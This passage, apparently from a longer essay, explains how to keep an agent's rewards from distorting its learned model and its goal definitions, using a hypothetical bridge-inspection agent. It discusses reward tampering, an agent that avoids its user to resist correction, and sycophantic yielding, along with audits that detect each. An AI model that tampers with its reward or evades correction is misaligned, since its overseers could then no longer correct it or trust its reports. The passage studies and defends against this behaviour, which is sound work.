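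Blinding is hardest when nobody knows what to look for, as in a search for new particles or unfamiliar kinds of damage. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes one compromise, which is to develop the method on a small part of the data and leave that part out of the final result. But blinding can't stop an agent from defining its goal too loosely. An agent can define "sound" as "no visible crack" before it sees any data and still follow the procedure perfectly.

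### Keeping reward out of the dynamics model

Training a neural network relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the network's errors. In agents such as DreamerV3, errors in predicted reward normally alter how the network forms its latent state. Designers can block the gradients from these errors, so that the reward predictor still uses the latent state but its errors no longer change how that state is formed.

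Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, tried this with an earlier agent, DreamerV2, on 55 Atari games. Scores rose in 15 games, fell in 22 and stayed within 5 per cent in 18. When they instead blocked the gradients that came from reconstructing images, scores fell in 51. DreamerV2 evidently learned most of what it needed from the images.

The drop in performance was clearer in *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026), whose agent predicts its own later representations of images instead of reconstructing the images. Blocking the reward gradients lowered its score on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, from 16.2 to 12.7 per cent. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a model that doesn't have to reconstruct images may depend more on reward to determine what information it keeps.

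Training a world model to reconstruct images can also leave out small details that matter. DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, and its designers suspect this was because the ball occupies a single pixel, so omitting it hardly affects the image error. The same is true of a hairline crack. DreamerV2 did badly even with its reward gradients, so restoring them may not be enough, and designers may need to make cracks a separate prediction target.

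An agent's current task can leak into its predictions, just as reward can. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that receives its current task as an input. If the part that predicts the future had access to the task, it might learn from recordings that diamonds tend to appear when someone has asked for them. The researchers therefore block that access, so the task can affect predictions only through the agent's actions. They also freeze the world model while the agent practises inside it. But before that, they train the model to predict rewards as well as video, so rewards can still influence which features it represents. This seems a sensible compromise, because it lets goals influence what the model represents but stops the current task from directly changing a forecast.

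None of these barriers controls which experiences the model learns from. The bridge agent that gave up on a sealant after three failures would have given up just as quickly even if its reward gradients had been blocked.

### Learning the model before the goal

Designers can prevent reward from steering the agent's exploration by withholding it until the agent has learned its model. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a single period of exploration can then be enough to find near-optimal policies for any number of reward functions. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and an acceptable loss of reward ε, the best methods need a number of episodes that grows as

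H³S²A / ε²

Ridel and Cohen (2026) prove in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors if the world's behaviour can differ from step to step. If the reward will come from a limited list fixed in advance, the S² in the leading term falls to S. Roughly, an agent that must be ready for any reward needs accurate probabilities for every possible next state, whereas one that knows the possible rewards needs only accurate averages.

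A bridge described by ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 states. Adding an eleventh feature doubles the number of states and quadruples the data needed to prepare for any reward. Counting only the leading terms, preparing for a fixed list of rewards would take about a thousandth as much data. But the data requirement of Ridel and Cohen's method for such lists has a second term, H⁴S²A/ε, which dominates unless ε is below 1/(SH), or about 0.0001 for ten-step episodes. With ε at 0.01, the method needs closer to a tenth as much data, ignoring constants and logarithms.

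The same result is encouraging for training on several goals, because at high accuracy a long list of goals needs little more exploration than a single goal. But the experiments on supervision rank showed that more goals help only if they require independent predictions. "Sound", "safe for lorries" and "years until the next repair" could all depend on the same photographs of cracks. Training on all three would then give the agent no reason to represent hidden damage.

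Reward-free exploration can also be dangerous, because an agent that has to learn about every state has to visit bad ones, including bridges close to collapse. Dreamer 4 avoids this by learning from recordings, and it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. However, recordings contain only what somebody chose to do and record. Once the model is ready, the designers still have to choose what in the model the reward depends on, and they might choose visible cracks.

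### Putting the goal's meaning out of the agent's reach

An agent may also be able to change its reward after the designers have defined it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. The agent might change the reward function itself or feed it false information.

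In one example, an agent moves around a grid that contains rocks and diamonds. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The agent can correct the function by visiting the user, or change what it rewards by stepping on certain squares. A standard reinforcement-learning agent makes the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects them all.

The proposed remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by the reward function it has now. If Θₜ is the setting of the function at time *t*, and the agent is choosing a plan at time *k*, the two kinds of agent maximise

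standard agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

agent using its current function: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world and the sum covers future steps. Suppose 80 of 100 bridges are sound, and the bridge agent could rewrite "sound" to include 15 damaged ones. The standard agent expects its daily reward to rise from 80 to 95. The other agent still counts 80, so it has no reason to rewrite the definition.

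But this agent may resist correction. If it foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues can prevent this by having the agent plan as if its current function would also govern all its future actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user or alter the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds. Designers who expect to refine what "sound" means should prefer this version, although it won't protect the definition from accidental changes.

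The guarantee assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That would be false if contractors read the agent's definition of "sound" and repaired bridges to match. Another proposal is for the agent to use the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. This removes the incentive to manipulate the user, but the agent may ignore a genuine correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy.

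A reward that depends on an agent's beliefs may stop matching those beliefs when the agent's ontology changes, as with Hibbard's agent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't tell designers how to specify a good reward function. The methods also remove only the agent's incentive to tamper, so training could still change what the agent counts as "sound" without the agent planning it. Designers therefore need someone other than the agent to check its concept of soundness, such as an inspector whose pay doesn't depend on what she finds. Her method should satisfy Kosso's independence criterion, so that it doesn't rely on the concept she is checking.

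The inspector should also choose which bridges to check. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increasing by two". A chatbot then supplied more examples. Of the people who got random examples that obeyed the rule, 29.5 per cent discovered it, compared with 8.4 per cent of those whose examples were chosen to fit their guess and 5.9 per cent of those who used the chatbot with its default behaviour. An inspector who checks only bridges the agent offers as typical sound ones could similarly become more confident in the agent's concept without learning where it fails.

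### When a safeguard also weakens learning

A safeguard can remove useful influence along with the harmful kind. Language models often give up correct answers when users object, a form of sycophancy, and developers can train them to stand firm. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training also makes models less likely to correct their mistakes.

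Four small models answered questions from four datasets and received one of two kinds of feedback after each answer. Pressure was a message that suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. Evidence was a note that supported the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own claim. A good model should keep its correct answers under pressure and change its wrong ones when it sees evidence.

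Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5 per cent of its correct answers under pressure, averaged over the datasets, and corrected 60.7 per cent of its wrong ones after reading a reference note. After training to resist pressure, it yielded 32.9 percentage points less often on EX-FEVER, a set of true-or-false claims. But it also corrected its mistakes less often, by 53.7 points when given a reference and by 48.9 points when the user made the same case.

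| Training objective | Cases where training met its objective | Of those, cases where the other behaviour got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | 12 of 16 | 9 |
| Update on evidence | 13 of 16 | 7 |

When the researchers trained for both objectives together, 7 of the 16 cases (each one model on one dataset) still improved on one measure and got worse on another. These counts include small and large losses alike. The trade-off isn't inevitable. On PopQA, a dataset of open-ended questions, training Llama-3.1 to resist pressure reduced how often it yielded by 41.9 points and also improved its response to evidence.

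The EX-FEVER result may also exaggerate the loss of good reasoning. On a true-or-false question, a model that switches its answer after any message will correct every mistake, so training it to switch less often would look like a loss of rational updating. The experiment had no irrelevant notes to tell the two apart. Indiscriminate switching is a weaker explanation for AQuA, where questions have five options and a switch can land on another wrong answer. There, the same training reduced corrections by 18.3 points with a reference and 53.2 points with a user's claim.

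Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons contributed to both behaviours, which could explain why training one affects the other. However, they measured both against a conversation with no second message, so some of the overlap may reflect a response to any message. Whatever the cause, designers who train the bridge agent to ignore a manager's insistence that a bridge is sound should also check that it still responds to an engineer's new measurements.

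### Auditing the bridge agent

An auditor can start by testing whether the agent's rewards affect its beliefs, as experiments on people do by varying their payoffs. She makes two identical copies of the agent and gives them the same records of a bridge whose alarm has gone off. One copy will earn a reward if the bridge is sound, and the other if it is damaged. She tells both copies that a coin toss decided which of them got which reward, and offers both the same extra reward for accuracy. She then compares the probabilities they assign to damage, rather than their decisions about repairs.

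The correct probability that the bridge is sound is 0.37. The copies might give any of these answers:

| When soundness pays | When damage pays | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.37 | The payoff didn't affect this belief |
| 0.47 | 0.28 | The payoff multiplied or divided the odds by 1.5 |
| 0.54 | 0.54 | Both copies share an error |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | Both copies may mean something else by "sound" |

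If the two copies answer 0.47 and 0.28, she should first check whether copies with the same payoff ever differ that much by chance. If they don't, the payoff has affected what the agent reports, and a probe could help show whether its estimate changed too. If both copies answer 0.54, preference may still have influenced the answer, because earlier training could have taught the agent to discount every alarm, whatever it now stands to gain. To find out, she would have to train new copies from the start with opposite payoffs. Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the agent looks for evidence fairly, because she chose the evidence it saw.

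Matching answers don't show that the agent has kept the right meaning of "sound" either. To check this, the auditor picks 100 bridges at random and has an independent inspector examine them, then repeats the inspection on the same bridges a year later.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges the agent calls sound | 90 | 95 |
| Bridges the inspector calls sound | 88 | 80 |

The totals give only a range for how often the agent and the inspector disagree. In the first year, the agent called between 2 and 12 bridges sound that the inspector called damaged, depending on how far their lists of damaged bridges overlapped. In the second year, it did so for between 15 and 20 bridges. Disagreements of this kind have therefore increased by at least 3, and the auditor should compare the lists bridge by bridge.

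The figures don't show who is right. The inspector may have become stricter, the bridges may have developed damage that the agent can't detect, or the agent may have changed its beliefs or its concept of soundness. To check the inspector, the auditor can mix the two years' records together, remove the dates, and ask the inspector to grade them again. To check the agent, the auditor can run the first year's copy on the second year's records. Suppose the current agent calls 95 bridges sound, 15 more than the inspector does. If the old copy calls 83 sound, changes in the agent account for 12 of those 15.

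She then asks the current agent, without using the word "sound", what an ultrasonic scan would find in the disputed bridges. If it correctly predicts serious flaws, it knows about the damage and has changed what it counts as sound. If it predicts no flaws and the scans find some, its beliefs are wrong, and its concept of "sound" may not have changed.

An agent's concept can change without becoming self-serving. The agent may have learned that certain flaws are harmless, which engineers could check with load tests before deciding whether to adopt its definition. To test whether reward caused the change, the auditor can train another copy of the first year's agent on the same year of records, but reward it for damaged bridges. If that copy calls only 75 bridges sound, the reward probably caused the change. If it also calls 95 sound, she should look for something the two copies share, such as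 a new camera that misses cracks.
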